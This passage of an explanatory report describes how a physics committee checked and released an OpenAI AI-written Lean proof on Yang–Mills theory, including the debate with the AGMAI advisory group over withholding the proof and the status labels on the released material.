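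Neither statement includes a list of axioms or results from Comparator or a second kernel. Antipov says the reviewers looked at the code's dependencies, which could mean its axioms or just the libraries it uses. The committee may have run some of these checks without reporting them in either statement, but anyone who wants to cite a result for the third or fourth question has to get it from the repository or produce it themselves.

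Producing it mostly takes computing time. One would note the version in `lean-toolchain`, build the project in a sandbox, and run `#print axioms` on the headline theorem and on any of the stronger tests that are Lean theorems. Lean 4.35.0 introduced `lake check`. If the project uses an older version, one can export the proof and give it directly to a current external checker. According to Breitner, when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche.

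## How the committee reviewed and released the material

OpenAI gave the committee control over both checking the proof and publishing it, so outsiders couldn't see the proof for two weeks after the announcement. By 25 November, when the committee released the last of the material it held, the wait had caused "a good deal of controversy", as Douglas and colleagues acknowledge.

### What OpenAI asked for

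OpenAI went to David Gross first, and Gross picked the committee's other four members, according to Matt von Hippel, the former physicist who writes 4 gravitons. The committee says it neither expected nor solicited the claim. According to DoNews, OpenAI wanted each group of shepherds to understand the proof, verify it, write an accessible explanation, check which earlier work it uses, and decide how to make the material public.

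That last task is unusual, because referees advise a journal on whether to print a paper but can't stop its authors from posting it online. Here OpenAI had left the decision to the reviewers, and the shepherds for its three results gave different advice. *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) based on interviews by The Verge, describes the three plans. The AI-written Kakeya proof went online at once so that mathematicians could organise their own study of it. For the computer science result, OpenAI was to set up an outside group to interpret it. The committee chose to keep the physics proof private, which OpenAI's arrangement didn't require.

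The committee listed its rules and procedures in a separate document attached to its statement of 3 November. The statement itself contains one rule, that the committee would announce any release of AI-produced material a full day in advance. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues added that they "feel strongly" that they should follow a policy they could apply to anyone, not only to OpenAI. Neither statement mentions payment or a confidentiality agreement, but this doesn't show whether there was either.

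### Four statements in a month

The committee issued its first statement within eight days of the announcement. It said it would check the claim carefully before distributing it, and described how the proof drew on Balaban's ideas. KITP, Gross's institute, summarized the statement and described the committee's task as interpreting all of OpenAI's physics results.

The second statement, of 3 November, narrowed this to a first task, the comparison of definitions described earlier. Douglas and colleagues hoped to finish it "very soon" and to release the Lean proof the following week. On 5 November, Lausson reported that the informal proof would take longer to release.

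The third statement came between 3 and 25 November and was most likely the announcement on Monday 9 November that the Lean proof would go on GitHub. Lausson reported that the code appeared the next day, so the committee met its target and gave the day's notice it had promised.

In its fourth statement, on 25 November, the committee gave its verdict on the first submission, defended its decision to withhold it, and ended the withholding. It announced the new release for the same day, which means it had dropped the one-day notice rule unless it had given notice separately.

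The committee's delay was shorter than OpenAI's. OpenAI dates its prose proof to 9 September, 62 days before the code became public. The first 47 days passed before OpenAI announced anything, and the committee's review took the other 15. The remaining material came out 15 days after the code.

### The case for releasing it at once

The most prominent critics were the members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, known as AGMAI. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent group instead, whose members take no payment for the work. They include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, who has worked on constructing Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions. Jaffe and Witten, who wrote *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* together, thus belonged to groups that disagreed about releasing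 the proof. (AGMAI made its request as a group, so this doesn't tell us what Witten personally thought.)

AGMAI asked for the proof within about a day of the announcement. In the passage that theHigherGeometer quoted on 27 October, the group expresses great respect for the scientists on the committee but argues that the proof should be released because understanding should develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. It adds that OpenAI had explained its delay by the need to finish the Lean version. Since that version was now complete, AGMAI saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

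Equal access matters most to people who work on the same problem. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, for example, could not see which of their own steps OpenAI had already completed. Jaffe and Douglas are specialists too, and even if neither used the proof for research, they had weeks to study it that others did not have.

According to IT Home, many of the researchers The Verge interviewed wanted the whole field to share the heavy work of verification, and asked why OpenAI should add a barrier by choosing the experts who would control it. OpenAI did choose Gross, but Gross chose the other members, so the complaint applies less to them. The committee also published two criticisms of OpenAI's submission, that a theorem was too weak and that credit to earlier work was missing. But the experts' good conduct doesn't address the complaint that everyone else had to wait.

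Mathematicians already had reasons to distrust OpenAI's releases. In September the company had announced many new results without giving details. AGMAI then asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it. People can now use an AI model to produce an argument that they can't understand, check or take responsibility for. The group also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use.

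About a week later OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers and said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. In posts on the blog page that begins with *AI and Chiral Fermions* (Woit, 2026), Woit writes that OpenAI had completely ignored the recommendations, and complains that the papers were badly organised and some of the proofs were wrong. AGMAI left it to mathematicians to judge how well OpenAI had followed its advice.

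Critics objected in early October that OpenAI had published too much with too little care, and at the end of the month that it was holding a result back. These objections are compatible, since researchers can want a readable, well-checked account and also want the raw proof in the meantime. AGMAI's request to the committee concerned only the proof.

In September, after the fluid-flow announcement, Woit had also demanded that anyone who proves a theorem with AI agents publish how they used them, just as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. This would let others use the same methods and help settle disputes about priority. The tasks that DoNews lists for the shepherds don't include finding out how the model reached its proof, so even a perfect review of the theorem might not meet his demand.

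### The case for checking it first

Douglas and colleagues defend the wait by noting that Lean can't settle whether the theorem matches the announcement. Their findings support them. The Lean version was complete on the day AGMAI saw no scientific reason for delay, but its main theorem was too weak.

Von Hippel had anticipated this in his 6 November post on 4 gravitons, written before the code came out, where he warned that there could be a loophole nobody had considered. He saw some logic in waiting, because OpenAI's earlier AI-written papers read like drafts that needed heavy editing, and because only people who know the physics can tell whether the mathematics is about Yang–Mills theory. But he found it hard to argue against more transparency. He suggested a compromise, which he called "goofy", of holding back the paper and releasing the Lean code for people to study.

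The committee followed nearly this order, releasing the code before the rest, except that it checked the code first. Its findings show that an expert check was needed, but they are weaker evidence that the check had to come before publication. If the code had gone online on 26 October, the same five physicists could have examined it in the same two weeks, with help from anyone else who was interested. Someone outside the committee might have found the weakness sooner.

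Because of the hold, the first release came with an independent account of the theorem. Without it, readers would have had a proof that compiles and OpenAI's description of what it proves, and few of them could have compared the two. The Kakeya proof was released immediately, and within two days Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, told The Verge that the conclusion looked well founded, but that he had not yet checked the Lean formalization. Such an early opinion is useful, but it falls well short of the committee's later report on Yang–Mills theory.

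Douglas and colleagues compare their hold to arXiv's. ArXiv, the site where physicists and mathematicians post papers before publication, holds submissions for a few days while moderators examine them. Douglas and colleagues argue that their own questions are harder and need more time. ArXiv's practice is a precedent for a short delay, but an author whose paper is on hold there can post it on a personal web page in the meantime. Readers of the Yang–Mills announcement had no other place to find the proof.

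The policy the committee recommends covers only material "whose publication is left to a group like ours" and does not require all AI proofs to wait. Other researchers have sent the committee work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory at its invitation, and they can still publish it whenever they like. OpenAI could have kept the same freedom by posting its proof and asking for a review at the same time.

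They also want the hold to last for a "short, fixed period". Their own hold was short, but they didn't publicly set an end date. On 3 November they said only that they hoped to end it the following week. A deadline would meet part of the critics' concern, because outsiders would know that a slow or inconclusive review couldn't keep a proof secret past that date.

### Why the committee stopped waiting

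On 25 November the committee stopped holding material back, though it still thinks a brief hold is valuable. It now says that a group should not set the policy it applies. Douglas and colleagues want physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society. No such discussion had taken place, so they released all the remaining OpenAI material they had, unchanged. They will do the same with any further material they receive until the discussion takes place.

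This gives AGMAI the equal access it wanted for everything after the first submission. But later claims will reach the public before anyone independent has compared the theorems with the announcements. That could matter more for the larger physics claims than it did for pure Yang–Mills theory, because including quarks and the other forces requires more definitions that could be wrong.

### Checked and unassessed material

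The committee's GitHub page now holds material that varies widely in status. The table also includes the work that other researchers have sent in, which the committee has not promised to publish.

| Material | Release | What the committee has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first submission, on pure Yang–Mills theory | Lean code on 10 November | Checked and reported on; it passed the committee's stronger tests |
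| The rest of OpenAI's material | 25 November | Unassessed; known problems listed, assessments to follow |
| Work by other researchers | Up to its authors | Reviews as time permits, with no promise to review everything |

Press reports can easily confuse the first two rows. The headline of Lausson (2026), dated 7 December, begins *Un théorème « un peu trop faible » au départ* and goes on to say that OpenAI believes it has proved Yang–Mills but that the physicists are publishing everything with the label "not assessed". The weak theorem comes from the first submission, which the committee has checked, while the label applies to the other material. Someone who read only the headline would conclude that the committee had reached no verdict on pure Yang–Mills theory.

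The committee compared the informal proof with the Lean code during the first review, but planned to publish it later than the code. If the informal proof was still unreleased on 25 November, it carries the label too, even though its theorem has passed the tests. Readers who want to cite it should check that file for the label.

"Unassessed" means that the committee has given no verdict on an item, although it lists any problems it already knows of. The absence of a listed problem is not an endorsement. The committee plans to recruit more experts for the remaining reviews, which will cover fair attribution as well as correctness. It also plans to organise meetings to help people understand the results, first for its own extended group and eventually for the wider community.
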